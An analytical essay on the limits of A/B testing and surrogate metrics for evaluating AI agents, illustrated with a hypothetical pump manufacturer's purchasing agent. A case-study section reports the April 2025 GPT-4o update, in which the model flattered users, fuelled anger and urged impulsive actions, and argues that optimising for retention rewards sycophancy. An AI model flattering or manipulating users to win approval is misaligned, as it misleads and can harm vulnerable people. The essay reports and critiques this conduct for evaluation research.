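In a typical retail campaign, customers spent an average of 7 dollars each, with a standard deviation of 75 dollars, because purchases were infrequent but large. The campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return at the assumed profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. The advertiser therefore had to detect an effect less than one two-hundredth the size of the standard deviation.

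Lewis and Rao calculate that a test with 200,000 people would fail to find any effect of this healthy campaign 74% of the time. With 2 million people, the advertiser would almost certainly learn that the advertisements did *something*. It would not learn whether they paid for themselves. On the same figures, a 95% confidence interval for the return would run from a loss of about 49% to a gain of about 99%. To tell a return of 15% from one of −5%, a difference that would matter for most investments, an advertiser would typically need hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. (One person-week is one person observed for one week.)

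Supply contracts vary much less than shopping does, so the manufacturer could run a somewhat shorter test. Suppose the final cost of a contract differs from the forecast with a standard deviation of 30%, and the new agent saves 5% on average. By the formula, the test then needs 576 contracts per variant, which would take 29 years in all. That is less than 46 years, but still longer than any manager will wait.

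Lopsided outcomes also make a test's false alarm rate unreliable. The usual test assumes that the difference between two averages follows a bell curve. This assumption is poor for metrics such as the number of videos a user publishes, where most users publish very little and a few publish a great deal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, found that many online metrics need hundreds of millions of cases before the usual test keeps false alarms within acceptable limits. In smaller samples, a test can be systematically too likely to approve useless changes, or too likely to reject them.

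The bias largely disappears if the two groups are the same size and their outcomes are spread in the same way. But Gong and colleagues note that platforms often give a new or risky version to fewer users as a precaution, which can make the results less reliable.

For agents, the error may well go in the dangerous direction. If most contracts turn out much the same and a very few are ruinous, a small trial of a new version will usually contain none of the ruinous ones. The formulas in *Beyond Normality* imply that the test will then declare the new version better too often. Gong and colleagues offer a correction that makes the test more accurate in limited samples. It helps with these false positives, but the manufacturer can't use it to learn how often disasters will occur if the trial contained none.

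### Do important decisions have large effects?

Someone might object that platforms need millions of cases because they are trying to detect tiny effects, whereas an agent's important decisions have large effects, which take far fewer cases to detect.

The formula partly bears this out. If the old agent succeeds in 40% of negotiations and the new one in 90%, about 15 contracts per variant are enough, and the manufacturer could sign them in nine months. (The formula is rough for samples this small, and an exact calculation asks for a few more.) The time needed rises steeply as the versions get closer or the failures get rarer:

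| Difference between the two versions | Contracts per variant | Time to sign them at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 40% or 90% | 15 | 9 months |
| Success rate of 60% or 90% | 34 | under 2 years |
| Success rate of 80% or 90% | 204 | 10 years |
| Success rate of 80% or 85% | 924 | 46 years |
| Disaster rate of 1 or 10 in 1,000 | about 1,080 | 54 years |
| Disaster rate of 1 or 2 in 1,000 | about 24,000 | 1,200 years |

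There is also a theoretical case for small tests. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) study how a company with limited capacity for experiments should divide it among new ideas. The answer depends on the tails of the distribution of the ideas' true effects, which represent the exceptionally good and bad ideas. If the tails are not too fat, most of the gains come from ordinary improvements, and the company should run a few large tests. If they are very fat, most of the gains come from rare, unpredictable successes, and the company should be "lean" and try more ideas in smaller tests, because a small sample is enough to detect a huge success (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018, *A/B Testing*, an earlier version of the paper).

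An agent's owner may sometimes be in this fat-tailed situation. Replacing the AI model that runs the agent could transform its performance, whereas changing one weight in a ranking formula rarely has such a large effect. A small test can also detect a serious failure. If an update cuts the agent's success rate from 90% to 40%, the same 15 contracts per variant will usually reveal it, though the owner will probably notice sooner without the test. But a lean strategy involves trying many ideas and keeping the rare winner, and at 30 contracts per comparison, the manufacturer could try only about one idea a year.

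The reply's larger weakness is that it conflates the size of the stakes with the size of $\delta$. $\delta$ is the difference in performance between two versions of the agent, not how much depends on the decision. The contract for electronic controllers might decide whether the manufacturer has a good decade, but two competent versions of the agent might still get nearly the same terms. Once an agent is reasonably good, many of its updates will probably change its performance just as little.

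Changes to websites typically move a metric by less than 1%, according to Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have worked on large-scale A/B tests at major companies. They cite Azevedo and colleagues' finding that a change to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, rarely had an effect above 0.3%. Changes to an agent may bring larger improvements, but its owner shouldn't assume they will.

An owner who looks for large effects in small samples will also find some that aren't real. Kohavi and colleagues examined a published experiment, based on 919 visits, in which rounding the corners of a website's buttons appeared to raise the click rate by 55%. They repeated the comparison on three other websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, and the estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero.

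Small tests exaggerate like this because only a large gap between versions can be statistically significant. In the manufacturer's test with 20 contracts per version, one version would have to beat the other by at least about 20 percentage points. If the true improvement is 5 points, the test will usually miss it, and any significant improvement it finds will be at least four times the true one. For the button experiment, Kohavi and colleagues estimate that if the true gain had been 2%, a statistically significant result would have overstated it by a factor of about 28 on average.

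Some apparent successes will be entirely false. Kohavi and colleagues cite a median success rate of 10% for A/B tests at several organisations. At that rate, 22% of statistically significant improvements are false alarms even when every test has 80% power, and smaller tests produce a higher share. The manufacturer can protect itself by distrusting spectacular results, but it then loses some of the speed that made small tests attractive.

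The reply hardly helps with rare disasters. Even if an update made disasters ten times as likely, raising the rate from one in 1,000 contracts to ten in 1,000, the manufacturer would need 54 years to detect the change, because 99% of contracts would still go through without a disaster. A developer that can pool results from many customers' agents might detect it far sooner, but only after enough of those customers had suffered the disaster.

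## What an average says about decisions that are unlike one another

Pooling results from many customers gives a developer more cases, but the cases will be very different from one another. The same agent might buy cardboard boxes for one customer, charter a ship for another and settle a patent dispute for a third. According to the argument that A/B testing doesn't carry over to agents, this variety is an obstacle because an average over such different decisions doesn't seem to describe anything.

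Platforms have always averaged over users who differ widely. A test of a feed counts both a teenager who opens the app forty times a day and a retiree who opens it on Sundays. If those differences don't spoil the test, it isn't obvious why differences between contracts should spoil a test of a negotiating agent.

### Random assignment works on unlike cases

An A/B test never compares two identical decisions. It compares two versions of a system, each over the cases it happened to get.

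Statisticians explain this with potential outcomes. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, imagines eight patients who each have two possible futures, one with a new treatment and one without. In the same way, contract $i$ has a cost $Y_i(A)$ if the old version of the agent negotiates it and $Y_i(B)$ if the new version does. Nobody can observe the difference for a single contract, because only one version gets to negotiate it. The test estimates the average difference over all $n$ contracts:

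$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)\right]$$

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* explains that random assignment lets researchers estimate this average even though they cannot observe any individual effect. The formula does not require the contracts to be similar.

Suppose the pump manufacturer has four contracts to negotiate, with these costs in thousands of dollars:

| Contract | Old version | New version | Effect |
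|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Screws | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Castings | 400 | 380 | −20 |
| Electronic controllers | 5,000 | 5,010 | +10 |

The new version saves $6,000 per contract on average. The manufacturer can't see the table, so it assigns two contracts to each version at random. If the new version gets the boxes and the controllers, its contracts cost $2,550,000 on average, compared with $230,000 for the old version's, so the new version looks $2,320,000 worse. If the assignment is reversed, it looks $2,332,000 better. These two results average to a saving of $6,000, the true figure, and so do the results of every other pair of opposite assignments.

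So the test is not biased towards either version, however different the contracts are. But the manufacturer runs it only once, and either result would badly mislead it. Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, warn that random assignment makes two groups equal apart from the treatment only on average, over many repetitions of the trial.

The objection therefore succeeds against the third condition as the argument states it. A test needs comparable groups, and it can get them from cases that differ from one another if there are enough cases. These differences mostly mean that the owner needs a larger sample, but they also cause some problems that a larger sample doesn't solve.

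### What the average leaves out

To average across cases, the owner needs one metric that makes sense for all of them. Cost alone is not enough even for supply contracts, because the manufacturer wants cheap boxes but cares most about an uninterrupted supply of controllers. If the agent also answers customer complaints and recruits warehouse staff, cost is no use, and the owner has to use a vaguer metric that applies to every task, such as whether the person who set the task was pleased.

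Even when all outcomes are measured in dollars, the owner must decide how much each case counts. Suppose the manufacturer's other 39 contracts are worth $100,000 each, and the new version saves 10% on all of them but pays 10% too much for the controllers. The average saving per contract is 9.5%, but the manufacturer loses $110,000 overall, because it saves $390,000 on the 39 contracts and loses $500,000 on the controllers.

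Weighting each contract by its value, the obvious fix, makes the controllers 56% of the total. The result then depends mostly on which version happened to negotiate them, so the manufacturer has close to a sample of one. Using percentages gives it a usable sample, but its most important contract barely affects the result.

An average can also improve while some group of cases gets worse. *Recurrent individual treatment assignment* shows that an unbiased estimate of an average effect can give no information about who should receive which treatment. Conversely, *Uncovering individualised treatment effects for educational trials* points out that researchers often discard a programme with no significant average effect, though it may have helped some pupils.

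An owner with plenty of data can look at the groups separately. The manufacturer might find that the new version is better at buying packaging and worse at buying electronics, and use each version where it does well. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each group, and it can't produce a group of controller contracts, because there is only one.

Finally, random assignment makes the comparison fair for the cases in the test, but the next case may be different. Suppose the new version did well in a year when suppliers were short of orders. If one of the two controller firms then buys the other, an agent that learned to play suppliers off against each other may negotiate badly with the one that remains. A platform can rerun its test next week if its users change their habits, but the manufacturer has to negotiate now and can't wait for another test.

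### One contract, several track records

Suppose the agent has completed 120 contracts, of which 96, or 80%, went well. Ten of the 120 were with suppliers that had at most one competitor, and only four of those went well. Ten others were for minor parts from the same firm that makes the controllers, and nine of those went well. The controller contract has something in common with both groups of ten, but no past contract belongs to both. The manufacturer's managers could defend 80%, 40% or 90% as its chance of going well, depending on which past contracts they compare it with.

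A case belongs to many classes, the success rate differs from class to class, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer estimating the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year. No past customer is exactly like Alice, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her in some respects, and the death rate it gets depends on which differences it ignores.

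Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that treating a probability as a degree of confidence doesn't solve the problem, so the managers can't simply settle on 70%. If any number is acceptable, the number is a poor guide to action, and if the evidence is supposed to constrain it, they need to know which evidence. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about doctors judging a single patient, for whom the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should shape their confidence.

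Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional resolves part of the puzzle. The chance of success is 80% given that this is one of the agent's contracts and 40% given that the supplier has almost no competition, and these statements don't conflict. But the manufacturer's problem is deciding which probability to rely on, and Hájek concedes that someone who has to act must still make that decision.

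The problem shrinks when there are many predictions to make. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that both fit the data, yet often disagree about individual cases by more than some margin $\varepsilon$. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the cases on which the first model's prediction is higher than the second's by more than $\varepsilon$, and separately those on which it is lower by more than $\varepsilon$. Take the larger group.
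2. In this group, the two models' average predictions are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the actual success rate must differ from at least one of them by more than $\varepsilon/2$.
3. Correct that model for this group, which reduces its squared error, and start again.

The analyst checks the reference class made up of cases on which the two models disagree. If one model predicts a 90% success rate for that group, the other predicts 70%, and the actual rate is 72%, then the first model needs correcting. Each correction lowers squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections have to end. When they do, the models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

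Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would bring two fairly good models to within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. A hospital or an insurer can collect that many, but the manufacturer would need 850 years. Even then, the controllers might be among the other 5% of cases. Roth and Tolbert write that scale does not solve the problem for any single individual.

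### Choosing a version and judging a decision

Alice and her insurer can use the same death rate for different purposes. The insurer wants its premiums to cover its claims, so it only needs the rate to be right over thousands of customers, even if Alice herself is a bad risk. Alice may be deciding whether to have an operation, so her own risk matters a great deal to her.

A platform is in the insurer's position with its feed, and so is the manufacturer when it buys boxes. Both need to know which version is better on average, and random assignment is a good way to find out when there are enough cases. The manufacturer is in Alice's position when it buys the controllers. It needs to know whether to sign *this* contract, and a test showing that the new version saves 5% on average doesn't show whether the agent has missed a clause that lets the supplier stop deliveries.

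An owner needs to judge the individual decision when later decisions can't make up for a bad one, when the decision is unlike any in the test, or when the owner must justify it to someone it affects. For example, if an agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, hearing that 97% of the agent's refusals are correct will not satisfy the customer.

Averages are still evidence about individual decisions. Doctors prescribe drugs based on trial averages, and they are right to when nothing sets a patient apart from the people in the trial. Likewise, an owner who knew nothing else about the controller contract should prefer the version with the better record. But the manufacturer knows a lot about the contract, including its draft terms, so it makes sense to have someone read them.

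### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had averages that favoured a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some people who had read the new version's answers were uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company did next.

OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

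Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, carried out safety checks, and asked experienced staff to talk to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good and the A/B test users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although Fortune notes that the company's published rules for the model already prohibited flattery.

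OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised users extravagantly, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

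*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and sent a handful to A/B testing. One, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the reviewers had identified the problem before the launch.

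More data would not have helped OpenAI here, because the metric had improved and users really did like HH better. A test with a hundred times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice. Users could tell whether they enjoyed an answer, but a person who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant is poorly able to judge whether that is true.

The wide release exposed the flattery within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, and some of them soon began to mock the model. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business idea. Users could see that single answers like this were bad without comparing averages, much as the expert testers had, and OpenAI could then withdraw the model in a day. The manufacturer, by contrast, can't withdraw its contracts, and hardly anyone reads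 them.

Less visible harm took longer to find. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

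OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Even a group that large can be too small a share of users to noticeably change an average. Some of these people would have had symptoms anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many ChatGPT harmed.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In April, it had overruled the impressions of experts who read individual answers. Such impressions could now stop an update even when the average result was good, though OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to be uneasy.

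OpenAI also improved its metrics. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A/B tests could therefore measure sycophancy once OpenAI had a metric for it.

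OpenAI explained that emotional dependency, though important, was harder to measure because it appears to be rare. As with the manufacturer's disasters, even a better metric would still require an enormous sample.

### Chatbots that keep people coming back

The GPT-4o update may have been an accident of one badly chosen reward signal, but A/B testing itself arguably pushes chatbots in the same direction. A company makes many changes to its chatbot and keeps those that raise the share of users who return. Some of these changes make the chatbot more helpful, while others make it more agreeable, less likely to admit that it doesn't know something, or more likely to end each answer by suggesting another question. Keeping people talking is often easier than helping them more, so over many rounds of testing the chatbot may become better at retaining users without becoming more useful to them, even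 if nobody at the company intends this.

An experiment supports the premise that people return to flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

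In form, this is an A/B test of two chatbots. A company that logged only ratings and return visits would launch the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues reached a different verdict because they also asked about the other relationship in the user's life, which a chatbot company doesn't normally measure. (They measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.)

The commercial incentive is strong. Low (2025) reproduces a report in which someone who worked on GPT-4o says that training on user feedback produced a "wow" bump in daily users, well beyond statistical significance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to The Information, growth recovered after two updates that gave the model a warmer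 personality. The updates also made it better at workplace tasks, so warmth may not fully explain the recovery.

OpenAI says people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That must be true of many of them, and retention would be a reasonable metric if it were true of all. A single A/B test also does little to shape a model, because it only determines whether a company keeps or drops a change. In the GPT-4o case, the reward signal based on users' ratings caused most of the harm, and the resulting model then came out best in the A/B test. OpenAI later launched GPT-5 even though it was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. A company can therefore resist the steady pressure to increase retention if it accepts somewhat slower growth.

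The same pressure could affect agents that do office work, because user approval is one of the few metrics that fit every kind of task. A purchasing manager who reads the agent's confident summary of the controller contract can give the summary a thumbs-up that afternoon, three years before anyone knows whether the contract was a good one.

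## Using early signals in place of slow outcomes

Platforms, too, run short tests and extrapolate from early signals to the results they care about. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed unanimously that platforms care most about quarterly or yearly business results, and that ordinary experiments can't run long enough to observe them. Delay alone therefore doesn't rule out A/B testing, as long as some early signal predicts the later result and the owner can tell that it does.

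### From the first week to the sixth month

The platform whose engineer halved the weight on comments wants to know how many days people will use the app in the sixth month, but its test lasts a week. It has to rely on proxy metrics, which are early measurements that stand in for an outcome that comes too late. A surrogate index combines one or more proxy metrics into a prediction of the late outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) build it from two sets of data. The older set records what users did early on and months later, but doesn't come from an experiment. The newer set comes from the experiment and records each user's version and early behaviour, but not the late outcome.

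1. In the older data, learn how the early signals predict the late outcome. Suppose that each extra day of use in the first week goes with 2 extra days in the sixth month, and each extra comment with 0.1 extra days.
2. Use these weights to predict sixth-month use for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups, as if it were an ordinary metric.

When the prediction is a weighted sum, the estimated long-run effect is

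$$\hat{\tau} = \gamma_1(\bar{S}_{1,B} - \bar{S}_{1,A}) + \gamma_2(\bar{S}_{2,B} - \bar{S}_{2,A}) + \dots,$$

where $\bar{S}_{1,B}$ is the average of the first signal in group B and $\gamma_1$ is the weight learned for that signal. If the new formula raises first-week use by 0.02 days and lowers comments by 0.05 per user, the predicted effect is $2 \times 0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ extra days in the sixth month. Without the weights, the team would have to judge by feel whether the extra visits make up for the lost comments.

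Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme whose long-run result they already knew. In the late 1980s, a trial in Riverside, California, randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme that helped them find work. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They learned the weights from 13,725 people in three other Californian locations and applied them to the first 18 months of data from Riverside. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have given 11.7 points, because the programme's effect shrank over time.

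With only one quarter of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues needed the nine-year results to be sure that six quarters were enough and one was not. They suggest that researchers build a "library" of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, so that a later job-training programme could use one.

### What has to be true

The method relies on the assumption that a change affects the slow outcome only through the early signals. If two users behaved identically in the first week, which version they had must make no difference to what they do in the sixth month. The assumption fails if the new formula makes the feed friendlier in a way that people only notice after two months.

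There must also be no confounding, meaning that nothing unmeasured affects both the early signals and the late outcome. Random assignment prevents confounding in the platform's comparison of the two groups, but the weights come from older data without random assignment. People with a lot of free time use the app often in both the first week and the sixth month, so part of the weight of 2 reflects free time, which the new formula doesn't change.

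Finally, the relation between early and late behaviour must be the same in the new experiment as in the older data. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. If the shop then tests a clickbait advertisement, clicks will rise without an increase in sales. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the shop's website, would reduce the error.

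Athey and colleagues prove that an owner can't test these assumptions without data that record both the version and the late outcome, which neither of the two sets does. They also show that if the early signals miss part of the effect and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with a long-run effect of any size.

On platforms, the assumptions are usually false. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after the test ends, so a week of early signals can't capture its whole effect. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for violations of these assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If the assumptions held and the relations were linear, the effects of changes would follow the same trend over time as the outcomes. The trends differed, and a mismatch this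 large would arise by chance about twice in 100,000 times.

### Right about the signal, wrong about the outcome

In the worst case, a change improves an early signal that has always accompanied good outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Dmitriev and colleagues mention a simple case in which a company raises its prices and revenue goes up, but then customers leave and revenue falls below where it started.

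The paradox can also come from confounding. Suppose the pump manufacturer finds that low prices went with reliable deliveries in its old contracts. Competition had produced both, because a dozen firms competing for an order have to be cheap and punctual. A new version of the agent then gets lower prices by pressing each supplier until it has no profit left, and the suppliers save money by using worse parts and shipping late. An index based on price would favour the new version, even though it lowered prices without the competition that had made deliveries reliable.

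### How often early results hold up

Early results usually lead platforms to the right decision, even though the assumptions fail. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,098 new variants in tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix. It used the first 14 days of a metric to predict the metric's average over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data. The two agreed about 95% of the time.

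This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect even after two months. Calling every test inconclusive would therefore have been right 79% of the time. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched after two weeks, 79% would also have qualified after two months. The two-week rule would have launched only 65% of the variants that qualified after two months, but none that the full data showed to be significantly harmful.

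Netflix can tolerate missing a third of the good ideas because it can run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more tests to make up for the misses, while shorter tests could allow up to four times as many. The manufacturer can't make up for misses this way, because its agent signs 40 contracts a year no matter how quickly the results arrive.

Netflix's forecast was also fairly easy to make. It reached only seven weeks ahead, and the 63-day average it predicted includes the first 14 days, so the early signal made up 22% of the outcome.

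Other companies report similar experiences. Most of the workshop participants did not think it was common for an effect to change sign over time, and suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. At Pinterest, a test of notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, so the early result greatly overstated the later effect but had the right sign.

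The participants added that there is little systematic public evidence on this, and that the long experiments companies do have are unrepresentative. Teams usually end a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that is obviously doing harm. So platforms know less about how well early signals predict bad outcomes than good ones, although an agent's owner has more need to predict the bad ones.

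An index can be useful even when its assumptions fail, because a platform deciding whether to keep a change mostly needs the sign of the effect, and a biased estimate often has the right sign. The participants found it hard to beat an "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on the metric the platform cares about, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. On social media, they said, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, a seven-day test will capture only about 15% of it, but a platform that knows the curve can estimate the final effect by multiplying the seven-day result by about seven.

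### Metrics that need fewer users

Early signals can also make tests smaller. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) worked with ShareChat and Moj, two short-video apps with over 160 million monthly users each. The apps' main metric was slow and insensitive, so many real improvements went undetected. Jeunen and Ustimenko combined faster metrics into a weighted sum, choosing the weights that would have given the clearest correct results in past tests. At best, this new metric matched the main metric's statistical power with 12% of the sample.

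The gain comes from a higher signal-to-noise ratio. If a metric's test statistic is $r$ times as large, the test needs $1/r^2$ as many users, so cutting the number of users to 12% of the original requires a statistic about 2.9 times as large.

A metric learned from past tests can give wrong results with high confidence. An earlier method chose the weights with the highest average test statistic. Jeunen and Ustimenko construct an example in which the metric chosen this way has no more power than a coin flip, because a very strong correct result in one test outweighs an error in another. Their own method gives little credit for extra certainty in tests that are already clear, so errors count for more. They still recommend using learned metrics alongside the main metric instead of replacing it.

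A larger sample doesn't fix a flawed proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates changes that do nothing for the outcome a company wants. A company that judges such changes by an imperfect proxy launches them more often as its tests get bigger, because a big test reliably detects any effect on the proxy, including effects that don't matter to the outcome.

Chou proposes combining the proxy with the real goal and shifting weight toward the goal as the sample grows. In one Netflix programme, clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, which the company values more. With 5 million users per variant, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. With 25 million, it put about 90% on plays. By the same reasoning, an owner with 20 contracts per variant has to rely almost entirely on the proxy, and has very little data to check whether the proxy is any good.

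### Changes that take time to notice

The known reversals are more common in some kinds of changes than in others. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality, games that push players too hard to pay, and some pricing experiments. The table gives three cases from their paper, two of which Cunningham and colleagues also describe. It also includes an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effect grew without changing sign.

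| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from its ranking formula | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook sends only the notifications it considers relevant | Time spent falls | Time spent higher than in the control group after a year |
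| Pandora plays more advertisements | Listening falls | Sensitivity over 21 months three times the one-month estimate |

In the Facebook ranking test, the signals that mattered most identified clickbait and pages full of advertisements. People click on clickbait straight away, but they probably need months to conclude that their feed has become worse and open it less often, so a short test misses the decline in use.

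The Pandora experiment is the best documented of the four. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to different levels of advertising and kept each person at the same level for 21 months, from 2014 to 2016. The heaviest level had more than twice as many advertisements as the lightest. Goli, Huang and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in advertising, and that listening is a habit that weakens gradually. In a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

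The one-month estimate had the same sign as the long-run effect, but a company that relied on it could still have made the wrong decision. Advertisements bring in money as soon as they play, while the loss of listeners builds up slowly. The company would have counted only a third of that loss and would probably have played too many advertisements.

Goli, Huang and colleagues also tested how well Pandora could have estimated the effects of advertising without an experiment. They applied several standard statistical methods to ordinary listening data, and many of the estimates were biased. Some methods even implied that more advertising would reduce subscriptions, although the experiment showed that it increased them, presumably because people paid to avoid the advertisements. The surrogate index could be biased too, because it learns its weights from the same kind of data.

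### An early signal for a three-year contract

Early signals are most likely to mislead when a change helps at first and does harm later, as clickbait does in a feed. A purchasing agent can easily make such a change by accepting a worse supplier to get a lower price.

Even a perfect early signal would shorten a test of rare decisions only slightly, because most of the time is spent accumulating enough decisions rather than waiting for their outcomes. If the signal showed on the day of signing whether each contract would succeed, the manufacturer's test for a rise in the success rate from 80% to 85% would take 46 years instead of 49.

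A graded forecast could do better than this because it leaves out some of the luck, such as port strikes. In the job-training study, the index's standard error was about 35% smaller than that of the nine-year measurement. A similar gain would cut the manufacturer's test to about 390 contracts per variant, or 20 years of signing. Matching the best result at ShareChat and Moj would cut it to 111 per variant, or between five and six years. However, Jeunen and Ustimenko learned their metrics from more than 150 comparisons in past tests, and the manufacturer has no such comparisons.

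The manufacturer has some possible early signals. On the day of signing, it knows the price, the penalties for late delivery and its rights to cancel. Within a week, an experienced buyer could read the contract and score it. After three months, the manufacturer will have seen the first deliveries, which are the closest thing it has to an autosurrogate.

Early signals can capture more of the effect for contracts than for feeds, because a negotiating agent's work ends when both sides sign, while a ranking algorithm goes on affecting users after the test. After signing, the version of the agent can matter only through the supplier it chose, the terms it agreed to and the goodwill it left behind. Measuring all three would capture nearly the whole effect, but it is hard to reduce a long contract to a few numbers without losing a clause that later turns out to matter.

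For boxes, the first deliveries should be a good early signal. If a supplier delivers every week, the manufacturer will have seen about 13 deliveries after three months, and a firm that is late with four of them will probably be late again. For the electronic controllers, the manufacturer fears a long shortage, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy, and three good months are little evidence about whether any of these will happen. Sigerson and colleagues report that autosurrogates can perform poorly when the outcome consists of infrequent, one-time events. Their example is travel bookings, where platforms have to look for other signs that a person intends to book. But travel sites have many bookings, so they can find out which signs are reliable.

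The manufacturer could try to learn the weights from its own buyers' past contracts. If it has kept good records for ten years, it would have about 280 completed three-year contracts. But the data would be confounded, because experienced buyers insist on stiff penalties when they distrust a supplier. The contracts with the stiffest penalties may well have had the *most* late deliveries. An index learned from these contracts would therefore count the new version's stiffer penalties against it, even if they made suppliers more punctual.

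The estimate might also look more certain than it should. Workshop participants noted that confidence intervals from a surrogate index are often much narrower than those from the real outcome, particularly when the proxies explain little of the outcome. The intervals account for ordinary statistical error but not for any remaining confounding.

Participants also agreed that an index works only within one class of experiments. A platform that applied weights learned from notification tests to a ranking test could get very misleading results. To use an index, the manufacturer would have to assume that weights learned from boxes and screws hold for controllers, and that suppliers treat an agent the way they treated the human buyers. Participants also expect simple proxies to do poorly when a change is radical, and replacing the buyers with an agent is a radical change.

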